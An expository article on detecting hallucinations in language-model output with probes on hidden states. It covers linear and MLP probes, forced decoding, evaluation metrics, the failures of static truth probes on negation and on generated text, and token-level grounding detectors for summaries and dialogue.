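# Detecting hallucinations while a language model writes free text

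## What is detected, and how a probe reads it

A large language model writes text in small pieces, each time choosing a likely continuation of everything before it. Nothing in that procedure compares the text with the world, and models regularly produce statements that are fluent, specific and wrong. Researchers call generated content a hallucination if it is either false about the world or unsupported by a source that the user supplied. Hallucination detection tries to find such content automatically. One approach uses a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes internally and outputs a probability that a given piece of the text is a hallucination.

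Hallucinations are hard to detect in long answers because true and false details appear side by side. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) includes a passage of legal text, written by a language model, that mixes the two. The passage reads like a careful case summary, with a full name (Jonathan M. Madero) and the make of a phone (a BlackBerry Curve 8330), but the model made up the phrase "at his residence in San Diego". A lawyer would need to know which words to distrust, so a single verdict on the whole answer would be of little use.

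How often models still hallucinate depends heavily on the questions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of correct answers on it, 68%, and a net score of 46. Under the scoring rule from the first version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2025), a correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer counts as zero. The model therefore answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left only about 10% without a definite answer. The questions are hard, and the latest version dropped those that had become too easy, so the 22% does not apply to everyday requests.

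Models do no better on long answers. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three-turn conversations about law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding, and checked the citations the models gave for their claims in every area except coding. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate of the models tested, 30%. Without search its rate was 60%, and the lowest rate without search was 54%, from GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode. Newer models have appeared since, and these questions too are hard by design.

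### Factual and grounding hallucinations

A factual hallucination is false about the world. A grounding hallucination lacks support in a text that the user gave the model to work from, such as an article to summarise. Either kind can occur without the other. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) uses a source passage in which a man named Deckard can now buy a Nubian goat for his wife, whose name is Iran. A summary saying that he can now afford to get her an animal is faithful. "Deckard can purchase a goat in Iran" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the passage. The passage neither supports nor contradicts "A Nubian goat is a British domestic goat breed", so that sentence is an extrinsic hallucination even though it is true. A summary that repeats an error in its source is grounded but false about the world.

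A grounding error can be as small as one wrong number. CH-Wang and colleagues also show a model summarising a hurricane forecast of 13 to 19 named storms, six to nine of them hurricanes. The summary gives the right number of storms but the wrong range for hurricanes, "six to 11".

An annotator can label a grounding hallucination from the source text alone, but has to find out what is true to label a factual one. The model may also produce the two kinds through different processes. CH-Wang and colleagues cite work by Monea and colleagues that found separate computations for recalling associations from memory and for using a text in the prompt. A probe that detects one kind may therefore miss the other, and results for the two should not be pooled.

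Terms vary between papers. Fan and colleagues call a hallucination "in-context" when it is judged against the supplied text, and "in-parameter" when it is judged against the knowledge stored in the model's weights. In-parameter hallucination is close to factual hallucination but not identical to it. If a model learned something outdated and repeats it, the statement agrees with its stored knowledge but is still false. Researchers can rarely inspect the training data, so they mostly check statements against the world instead.

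Web search makes the distinction even less clear, because a model that cites a page also has a source that its claims should match. On research questions, GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode with web search cited a wrong or non-existent reference for 6.4% of claims. For 51.6%, the cited work existed but did not support the content of the claim.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A year such as 2002 may be split into two tokens, "20" and "02". If the true year is 2003, only the second token is wrong. A span is a run of consecutive tokens, such as a name or a date, that carries one label.

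The model turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds a vector computed from this token and the ones before it, then a feed-forward step adds another vector computed from the result. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that appears in much of this research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so an answer of 500 tokens produces 16,000 hidden states. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token and picks one.

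One reason such a vector might carry information about truth is that the model's next word ought to depend on how well it recalls the subject. Obeso and colleagues cite interpretability research by Ferrando and colleagues and by Lindsey and colleagues, who found directions in hidden-state space that correspond to whether the model knows an entity and influence whether it answers or declines. A second model that sees only the finished text cannot access that signal directly. But a probe will use any pattern that separates its training labels. If models invent citations more often than city names, a probe can score well partly by recognising citations, so high scores alone do not show that the model has an internal record of its errors.

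### Linear and MLP probes

The simplest probe is linear. It takes the hidden state h of one token at one layer and computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is an offset. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, compared with eight billion in the model.

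To train the probe, researchers collect hidden states with labels y, where y = 1 marks a hallucinated token and y = 0 marks any other token. They then adjust w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], averaged over the examples. This loss grows steeply as the probability the probe assigns to the wrong label approaches 1. Training the probe does not change the language model.

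Geometrically, a linear probe draws one flat boundary through the space of hidden states, with hallucinations on one side and everything else on the other. It works when some fixed direction separates the two groups. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with at least one intermediate layer, is more flexible. With one such layer the MLP probe is

p = σ(w₂·ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

Multiplying h by the matrix W₁ gives many weighted sums, and b₁ adds an offset to each. ReLU then replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The remaining terms, w₂ and b₂, form a linear probe on the result. The ReLU lets the probe join many flat pieces into a bent boundary. The extra layer would add nothing without it, because the formula would reduce to a single weighted sum.

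A made-up example shows how an MLP probe can help. Suppose that a high value along some direction went with invention in biographies, but with truth in summaries of court cases. No single weighted sum of that value and the type of text would classify all four combinations correctly. An MLP probe could do so with two intermediate units, one positive only for biographies with a high value and the other positive only for court cases with a low value. Their sum would be positive only when the text was invented. Whether real hidden states follow such patterns has to be tested. An MLP probe can also memorise quirks of a small training set far more easily than a linear probe, because it has many more adjustable numbers: about a million for Llama-3.1-8B with 256 intermediate units.

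### Forced decoding

Training a probe requires labels, and free text can't be labeled until somebody has checked the answer. By then the hidden states from the original run are usually gone. Researchers can recover them with forced decoding, in which they run the prompt and the finished answer through the same model without generating any new text.

Running the finished text back through the model reproduces the hidden states from generation, because attention in these models runs only backwards. CH-Wang and colleagues describe each state as depending on the prompt and the response generated so far, so later tokens cannot change it. Chance enters generation only when the model picks a token, so the same text gives the same states, apart from small rounding differences between hardware and software set-ups. The prompt, including any hidden instructions from the developer, must match exactly,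 as must the weights and the division into tokens.

Researchers can train the probe before attaching it to the live model. They can generate thousands of answers, spend weeks labelling them, run each through the model once to store its hidden states, and train the probe on the stored vectors. The live model already computes these hidden states as it writes, so a linear probe adds one weighted sum per token. Each token's score is available while the model is processing that token to choose the next one, which is soon enough to warn a reader or halt the answer.

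Forced decoding also works on text the model didn't write. Researchers train static probes this way, using supplied pairs of true and false answers, but this doesn't show whether the probes work on text the model generates itself. One model can also process another model's output in the same way.

### Other methods and what they cost

Several other methods detect hallucinations without a probe. The simplest use the model's next-token probabilities and add almost no computation. Entropy is high when many continuations were plausible, and perplexity is high when the model chose tokens to which it had assigned low probability. Both mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. Repeated sampling avoids this by having the model answer the same question several times and measuring how much the answers differ in meaning (semantic entropy is the best-known such score), but it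 requires generating several answers for every one the user receives. Other methods split the finished answer into single claims and look each one up. According to Obeso and colleagues, one sentence can yield tens of claims, each of which takes several searches and calls to a language model. The checker that Fan and colleagues built allows up to five rounds of search per claim and opens full web pages and PDFs, since search snippets often omit the relevant passage. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains separate models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters as detectors. This works without access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, but it requires running a second network over all the text.

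Search is the most thorough of these methods, but it still makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from ten answers, Fan and colleagues' checker agreed with two postgraduate annotators on 87.9% of the decisions about content, while the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% after about ten hours of work. Researchers often take a probe's training labels from a search pipeline, so the probe inherits the pipeline's mistakes. A probe also requires the labelling work itself and access to the model's hidden states. Customers who use a closed model through a web interface don't have that access.

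### Measuring a detector

A probe outputs a score, and flagging hallucinations requires choosing a threshold for that score. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the probe without choosing one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

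If a model's answers contain 1,000 entities (names, dates, citations), 100 invented and 900 correct, there are 90,000 pairs of one invented and one correct entity. An AUROC of 0.9 means that the invented entity has the higher score in 81,000 of these pairs.

Recall at 10% false positives describes performance at a single threshold, set so that one correct entity in ten scores above it. Here that makes 90 false alarms. Recall is the share of invented entities that also score above the threshold. If recall is 70%, the outcome is as follows.

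| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Correct | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, which here is 70 out of 160, or 44%. More than half of the flags would be false, even though the detector catches most of the inventions. Some papers combine precision and recall in the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.54 here.

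Recall at a fixed false positive rate only loosely constrains AUROC, the other main metric. A detector with 70% recall at 10% false positives can have an AUROC anywhere from 0.63 to 0.97, depending on how it performs at other thresholds. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is more informative for someone who has to deal with the false alarms.

Unlike these two metrics, precision depends strongly on how common hallucinations are. A rate of one in ten is realistic for some models. In OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 9.6% of the claims by gpt-5-main and 4.5% of those by gpt-5-thinking were incorrect. At 4.5%, with the same recall and false-positive rate, the detector would have a precision of only about 25%. Developers' own rates deserve some caution. Fortune (2026) found that the hallucination rate on OpenAI's announcement page for GPT-6 Astra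 went from 4.2% to 2% within hours on launch day.

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is the wrong measure for this task. The detector in the table is right in 880 of 1,000 cases, or 88%, but a detector that never flags anything would be right in 90%. The problem is worse when decisions are counted by token. If a 500-token answer contains one invented date three tokens long, a detector that flags nothing is 99.4% accurate.

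The same imbalance biases training, because a probe can lower its average loss by giving every token a low score. Min and colleagues saw this bias in their detector and corrected it by giving the rare hallucinated tokens more weight in the loss. Obeso and colleagues weight each token inside a labelled name or date ten times as heavily as the ordinary words around it.

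## Static probes on paired answers, and the test on generated text

Researchers who built the first truthfulness probes did not face this imbalance, because they chose the text themselves. They prepared short statements, about half of them true, gave each a single label, and fed them to a language model by forced decoding. The probe usually read only the hidden state of the last token, which can contain information from every word before it. Researchers call this the paired-example setting, and the static probes they train in it often score well on supplied statements. There is less evidence on whether these probes still work when the model writes the text, and the findings conflict.

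### True and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built a static probe called SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). They collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made the statements for the first five topics from tables. For example, the row for hydrogen gave the true statement that its atomic number is 1, and they made a false statement by replacing the 1 with 34, a value from another row. For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, and two annotators checked the output.

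SAPLMA is an MLP probe with three intermediate layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not rely on memorised facts about the test topic. At the best layer, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b, an early open model from Facebook, and 83% for Llama 2 7B. With Llama 2, accuracy was 92% on cities but 69% on elements, and Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the model's training data contained much more about cities. The same classifier applied to BERT, an older language model, reached 54%, barely better than guessing.

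They also shuffled the labels to see how much the MLP could memorise. It fitted 62.5% of the shuffled training labels, compared with 86.4% of the real ones. Most of its success in training therefore came from some regularity in the hidden states, which could be truth or something that happened to correlate with truth in these statements.

Burns and colleagues had already tried to find truth without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, appeared in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It turns each question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". Exactly one of them is true, so a probe p that tracks truth should give them probabilities that add up to 1. The training loss for one pair is

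(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. Without the second, the probe could answer 0.5 every time and have zero loss. But a probe that gives 1 to every "Yes" statement and 0 to every "No" statement also has zero loss, regardless of which statements are true. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues standardised the hidden states of the "Yes" and "No" versions separately before training, which should remove the average difference between them. They reported accuracies often above 80%. The method needs both members of each pair, so using it on free text would mean writing an opposite for every claim the model makes.

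Other researchers kept the labels and simplified the probe. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found evidence that large enough models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. They proposed mass-mean probing, which takes its direction directly from the averages of the two groups. With μ₁ for the average hidden state of hallucinated examples and μ₀ for that of correct ones, the direction is

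δ = μ₁ − μ₀

and the score of a new hidden state h is δ·h. (Marks and Tegmark worked with true and false statements, but swapping the groups only reverses the sign.) Training consists of computing two averages. The direction δ is the mean-shift direction, and the largest study of static probes for hallucinations is built around it.

### What happens when the statements contain "not"

If a probe tracks truth, negating a statement should flip the probe's output. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested this with a reconstruction of SAPLMA on LLaMA 30b. On scientific facts, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. On negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell below chance, to between 37% and 41%.

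A probe that ignored the word "not" would give each negated statement the same verdict as the original. Its accuracy on the negated statements would then be about 100% minus its accuracy on the originals, or 17% to 19%. The observed accuracies lie between that and chance, so negation changed many verdicts, but far fewer than it should have.

Levinstein and Herrmann tried to fix this by adding the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, then testing again on the negated facts. Accuracy rose only to between 53% and 60%. They argue that the probes had found a feature such as "true and contains no negation", which matches the labels perfectly when the data contain no negations. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) also point out in *Truth is Universal* that Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements. Levinstein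 and Herrmann concede that more varied training data would probably help. More fundamentally, they worry that researchers can only label statements whose truth is uncontroversial, and among those, "true" nearly coincides with "commonly believed" and "found in textbooks".

Contrast-consistent search did no better on simple sentences and their negations. The loss was low, but accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each group was true. It had separated the sentences by whether they were negated, which the standardisation was supposed to prevent. This result shows that logical consistency is not enough to identify truth, but it does not overturn the figures from Burns and colleagues, who used longer and more structured pairs, such as film reviews with a positive or negative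 label.

Rewording, like negation, can cause problems for probes. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests the SAPLMA classifier on transformed versions of its datasets, using the layer that worked best on the originals. It concludes that truthfulness representations rely on superficial resemblance.

### How much of the signal lies in one direction

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, asked how complex a static probe has to be. They used three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and three datasets of supplied answers. TruthfulQA (4,135 examples) has questions that invite common misconceptions, so its errors are factual. HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848) contain dialogue replies. FaithDial tests whether a reply is faithful to a source, so its errors are grounding errors. For each example, they used the hidden state of the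 last token. They trained on four fifths of the examples and tested on the rest, repeating this five times.

The table gives AUROC averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection onto the mean-shift direction | 0.834 |
| Logistic regression on 100 randomly chosen neurons | 0.840 |
| Mean-shift direction plus four others | 0.891 |
| Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
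| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| MLP probe with 256 intermediate units | 0.952 |

Logistic regression is the linear probe described in the previous section. An L2 penalty adds the squared weights to the training loss, which keeps the weights small and makes the probe less likely to fit noise in thousands of dimensions.

The MLP comparison is the study's firmest result. In all nine combinations, the MLP probe scored within 0.002 of the penalised linear probe, sometimes above and sometimes below, so a nonlinear boundary did not help on supplied answers read at the last token. The SAPLMA design scored lower than both, at 0.919, which suggests that careful regularisation matters more than extra layers. Larger models did not need a more complicated probe either. On TruthfulQA, the best single-layer linear probe scored 0.865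 for a Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters and 0.979 for Llama-3.1-70B.

Lee and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a single mean-shift component overwhelmingly dominates the signal. Every trained linear probe also uses a single direction, given by its weights w, but that direction differs between probes. Projecting onto the mean shift δ misorders 16.6% of the pairs of hallucinated and correct examples, compared with 4.8% for the penalised linear probe. A probe that sees 100 neurons picked at random from roughly 4,000 does at least as well as this projection, so the information is spread widely.

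Linear discriminant analysis helps explain the gap. It uses the direction Σ⁻¹δ, where the matrix Σ describes how hidden states vary within each group. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the states vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. For a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, Σ has about eight million distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from a few thousand examples. Shrinkage makes the estimate more stable by pulling it towards a simpler matrix. With shrinkage, AUROC rises from 0.834 to 0.920, closing 73% of the gap to 0.952.

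So the two groups differ mainly in their averages, and a flat boundary separates them well. But the best flat boundary also depends on the whole pattern of variation around those averages, so δ alone approximates it poorly.

### Why removing the direction proves little

Lee and colleagues offer more evidence for a one-dimensional signal. When they removed each hidden state's component along the mean-shift direction δ and trained logistic regression on the rest, AUROC fell to 0.499. They conclude that this direction is necessary for detection.

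The collapse follows from the procedure, whatever the data look like. The two averages differ by exactly δ, so once that direction is gone the averages are the same. Take a linear probe with all weights at zero and an offset that gives every example the probability n₁/n, the share of hallucinated examples in the training data. The slope of its total loss with respect to the weights is

Σᵢ (n₁/n − yᵢ)hᵢ = n₁(μ − μ₁) = 0

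where μ is the average of all hidden states, which equals μ₁ when the two groups have the same average. The loss of logistic regression is convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys, so a point with zero slope is already the best one. An L2 penalty changes nothing, since it too is smallest at zero. The trained probe gives every example the same probability, and its AUROC is 0.5.

If a thousand neurons each carried a faint, independent clue, the vector δ would list a thousand small differences, and removing this one direction would cancel all of them. Logistic regression would then fail just as it did in the experiment, even though the original signal was not one-dimensional. The same reasoning applies to a second test, in which Lee and colleagues subtracted each group's own average and got 0.503. Marks and Tegmark mention in their acknowledgements the link between mean differences and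 "linear erasure", the deliberate removal of everything a linear classifier could use.

The test also does not show whether a curved boundary separates correct answers from hallucinated ones. If correct answers formed a tight cluster and hallucinated ones a ring around it, the two groups would have the same average and a linear probe could not separate them, but an MLP probe could do so perfectly. Training an MLP on the hidden states after the removal would show whether any such structure remains. The case for using linear probes on paired examples rests on the MLP comparison with the full hidden states, so it does not depend on the removal experiment.

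### The direction changes with the dataset

A probe would be much more useful if the same direction worked on every dataset. Lee and colleagues computed δ separately for each dataset and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average between datasets was about 0.12, an angle of 83 degrees. This is well above the 0.013 expected from random vectors with the same number of dimensions, so the directions have a little in common. When they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories, the cosine similarity between the two halves' directions was 0.849, an angle of about 32 degrees.

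The mixture of factual and grounding errors cannot explain all of this, because the two dialogue datasets were further apart from each other than either was from TruthfulQA, with cosines between 0.075 and 0.098.

Lee and colleagues think that different types of hallucination occupy different directions, and they take the high similarity within TruthfulQA as evidence that the result is not just an effect of formatting. But the two halves of TruthfulQA share a format and a writing style as well as a type of error, so we would expect a high cosine within the dataset and a low one between datasets under either explanation. Distinguishing them would require the same type of error in two formats, or two types in one format.

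The paper did rule out the simplest shortcut, answer length, which alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.61. It also tested the effect of shifting Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states along δ while the model answered TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Accuracy changed by 0.058 over the full range of shifts, while ten random directions showed no trend. This suggests that the direction affects what the model chooses, though the test covered only one model and one dataset. The sign is puzzling because the paper defines δ as pointing from correct to hallucinated answers, yet its appendix treats adding δ as a move away from hallucination.

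Probes also transfer poorly between tasks when models write their own answers. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had three models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. A language model judged each answer against the reference answer, and a linear probe predicted correctness from the hidden state at the end. Probes worked on their own task but usually lost much of their performance on others. Most cosines between the probes' weight vectors were below 0.5. The exception was TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two collections of general-knowledge questions, whose probes had a cosine above 0.7 and transferred well between them.

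Azizian and colleagues then tried three ways around the problem. They trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, where it did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh task itself. A probe whose direction could be any weighted sum of the other six tasks' directions also did much worse. Finally, they combined 16 small neural networks with a gate that chose between them for each input, but this nonlinear detector did no better on the unseen task than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks. The experiment does not show whether an MLP probe would beat a linear one on a task that both had trained on.

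Differences between tasks can also inflate a score. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined RAGTruth, a set of model-written responses in which human annotators marked grounding errors. One of its three tasks asks the model to turn structured data into text, and 86% of Llama-2-7B's responses to it contained hallucinations, compared with roughly half of its responses to the other two tasks. A rule that flags every response to the data task and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.704 for SAPLMA. When trained on RAGTruth and tested on another dataset, SQuAD, linear probes scored 0.514 and SAPLMA 0.552.

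### From supplied answers to the model's own

The experiments with several datasets vary the questions, so they can't isolate the effect of who wrote the answer. Lee and colleagues kept the questions the same in a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA. The model generated 817 answers, of which 447 were correct and 370 were hallucinated. The best probe on supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.943. When they scored the generated answers using the mean-shift direction from the supplied answers, the AUROC was 0.477. The directions computed from the two kinds of text had a cosine similarity of −0.095.

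With this many examples, a detector with no skill would typically score within about 0.02 of 0.5, so 0.477 is indistinguishable from chance. The dataset was the same on both sides, so a change of subject is a much weaker explanation here than in the comparisons between datasets. Lee and colleagues conclude that detection during free-form generation is "a separate research direction". They use the same distinction to explain two results that seem to contradict theirs. Liang and Wang found that MLP probes beat linear ones on single tokens, and a method called DRIFT transferred between datasets in free-form text.

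The pilot supports less than this. The 0.943 and the 0.477 come from different detectors. The first is a probe with a full set of trained weights, and the second is the projection onto δ alone. For the base version of the same model, the projection scored 0.815 on TruthfulQA's supplied answers. A fall from about 0.815 to 0.477 is still a complete failure, but the pilot did not test the better probe on generated text. The 0.943 may also be somewhat too high. The 4,135 supplied answers come from TruthfulQA's 817 questions, or about five per question. Lee and colleagues describe balancing the labels between training and test sets, but they do not mention keeping all the answers to a question in the same set. If they did not do this, the test set could contain false answers that closely resemble ones the probe was trained on.

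More importantly, the pilot has no probe trained on the generated answers, so we can't tell whether those answers carried a signal in another direction or hardly any signal. Azizian and colleagues found that linear probes worked on models' own short answers when trained on such answers, which suggests that retraining a linear probe may be enough. The pilot also included no test of an MLP probe on generated text, so its results don't show that free-form text needs a nonlinear probe.

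An older result suggests the opposite. Azaria and Mitchell tested the SAPLMA probe on sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself. They gave the model a true statement, let it write the next sentence, and removed anything that was not a factual claim. Three people checked the remaining 245 sentences with web searches and agreed on nearly 98% of the labels. About half the sentences were true. They had trained the probe only on supplied statements, and at its best layer it reached an AUROC of 0.76 and an accuracy of 64% on the generated sentences.

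The two measures differ because SAPLMA's ranking of sentences mostly carried over to the generated text, but its threshold was too low. It classified about 70% of the generated sentences as true, perhaps because most of them sounded plausible. When Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to choose a higher threshold, which averaged 0.88, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why one static probe kept working and the other failed. SAPLMA used the full hidden state and was trained on six topics, whereas Lee and colleagues transferred a single direction from one dataset. OPT's sentences were short factual statements, much like those in SAPLMA's training data. TruthfulQA's questions, by contrast, are meant to draw out falsehoods that people commonly repeat, and a model may produce these with the same confidence as facts. Training one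 penalised linear probe on supplied answers and another on generated answers to the same questions, then testing each probe on both, would settle much of this.

Srey, Wu and Luu (2025), in *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes*, give a rough idea of how much harder model-written text is, even for a probe trained on it. They trained SAPLMA on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 80% of each collection for training and the rest for testing. Average accuracy was 90% on a collection that consists mostly of Azaria and Mitchell's supplied statements. It fell to 73% on ChatGPT's answers to difficult questions and 74% on Wikipedia continuations by six other models, which is still well above chance. Both of these collections were written by models other than Llama and covered harder subjects, so authorship accounts for an unknown part of the drop. Contrast-consistent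 search reached 63% on the mostly supplied statements and 57% on each of the other two collections.

### How the two settings differ

The most obvious difference is who wrote the text. In paired examples, the model processes words it might never have generated, and an unlikely word could leave a trace of its improbability in the hidden state. When the model writes the text itself, every token was likely enough to be selected. The average improbability of the words in an answer does not explain the success of static probes, since perplexity, which measures it, scored only 0.533 in Lee and colleagues' experiments. A probe might still respond to one unlikely word near the end, or to the way people phrase an answer they know to be false.

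Errors in the static dataset also arise differently from errors in free writing. Azaria and Mitchell made their false statements by swapping values between rows of a table. A model that has stored hydrogen's atomic number can register a conflict when it reads 34. When a model writes freely, it often goes wrong because it has no stored fact to draw on. Azaria and Mitchell describe a model that has written "Tiztoutine has a population of" about a small Moroccan town and must now produce a number it never learned. They also describe how earlier words can rule out a correct ending. After writing that the town is in "the republic of", the model can no longer finish correctly, because Morocco is a kingdom, and it continues with Niger. A static probe that detects conflict with stored knowledge may miss a guess. CH-Wang and colleagues directly compared inserted errors with natural ones in summaries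 and dialogue.

In the paired-example setting, each label applies to a whole statement, and the probe reads the hidden state after the last word. In a long answer, the error may be a single date in the middle of a paragraph. A probe that flags the error as it is written has to judge the date before the sentence is finished. Reading the hidden state later does not solve the problem, because by then it reflects many claims, some right and some wrong. Azaria and Mitchell suggested, but did not test, subtracting the hidden state at the end of the previous statement from the current one, so that mainly the newest claim would remain.

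Hallucinations are also much rarer in long answers than in the paired datasets, which lowers a detector's precision and makes it harder to train.

In Lee and colleagues' pilot, each generated answer still had one label, and 45% of the answers were hallucinated. The only changes were who wrote the text and how the errors arose. Neither rare hallucinations nor token-level labels therefore caused the failure, and a detector for long answers has to handle both of these difficulties as well.

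## Unsupported statements in summaries and dialogue

In December 2023, CH-Wang and colleagues made an early attempt to score a model's own text token by token. Their detector covered only grounding hallucinations. Their model, Llama-2-13B, and most of the methods they compared their probes with are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But they also compared training the same probes on the model's own errors with training them on constructed ones. That comparison still matters to anyone who wants to train a probe on constructed examples.

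### Three tasks and their labels

CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama-2-13B summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, write the next reply in a conversation using a supplied fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes such as price range and customer rating. They chose the number of worked examples in each prompt so that the output would include both grounded and hallucinated responses. Hallucinations appeared in 28% of the 4,684 summaries, 70% of the 924 dialogue replies and 54% of the 4,998 restaurant descriptions.

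Annotators marked minimal spans, the smallest pieces of text that would have to change to make a response grounded. For example, if the supplied fact is that three consecutive strikes in bowling are known as a "turkey" and the reply has "four" instead of "three", the annotator marks only "four". Some rules are stricter than a casual reader would expect. If the data give a restaurant's customer rating as "low", "1 out of 5" is a hallucination, and so is "high prices" for a price range of more than £30. If a dialogue reply only expresses an opinion and ignores the supplied fact, the entire reply counts as a hallucination.

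Three people annotated each response, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two marked it. Fleiss's kappa for whether a response contained any hallucination was 0.39 for summaries, 0.50 for dialogue and 0.55 for restaurant descriptions, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators usually agreed on what was wrong but not on where the span began and ended. For a restaurant described as "high rated", one annotator marked both words and another only "high". A probe trained on such labels learns the annotators' conventions as well as any signal in the hidden states.

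### Three probes

CH-Wang and colleagues trained a separate probe after every attention step and every feed-forward step, which makes 80 positions in a model with 40 layers. The simplest was the linear probe, which reads one token's hidden state. The attention-pooling probe also reads the earlier tokens of the response. For token i it computes

p = σ(w·h̄ᵢ), where h̄ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ and αᵢⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

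Both sums run over response tokens 1 to i. The probe learns a second list of weights, q, together with w, and q·hⱼ determines how much token j counts. The exponentials make every αᵢⱼ positive, and the division makes them add up to 1, so h̄ᵢ is a weighted average of all the hidden states so far.

Earlier tokens can help because, as CH-Wang and colleagues suggest, the signal may appear a few tokens before the wrong word, or only after it, when the model processes what it has just written. Pooling also keeps a single error from being averaged out in a long response. If one token out of 100 is wrong, a plain average gives it 1% of the weight. If its value of q·h is 6 higher than that of every other token, pooling gives it e⁶/(e⁶ + 99), or about 80%. To judge a whole response, CH-Wang and colleagues pooled over all its tokens and trained the probe to predict whether any of them was hallucinated.

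The third design, the ensemble, is a logistic regression that takes the outputs of all 80 trained probes and learns a weight for each.

### Scores against a human expert

The table gives F1 for deciding whether a response contains any hallucination. The random detector flags responses at the rate that gave the best F1 on separate data.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
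| Random flags | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Average log-probability of the tokens | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) as a judge | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Attention pooling, best single layer | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Attention pooling, ensemble | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The random detector scores so well on dialogue because F1 rises with the share of hallucinated responses. When 70% are hallucinated, flagging every response gives a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82. On dialogue and restaurants, the older methods barely outperformed random detection, while the probes did considerably better.

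On all three tasks, the probes also predicted the majority vote of three other annotators better than the human expert did. The expert had seen the training labels and done a practice round with feedback, but the probes had been fitted to thousands of those annotators' decisions. This is an advantage when the annotators agree only moderately with one another.

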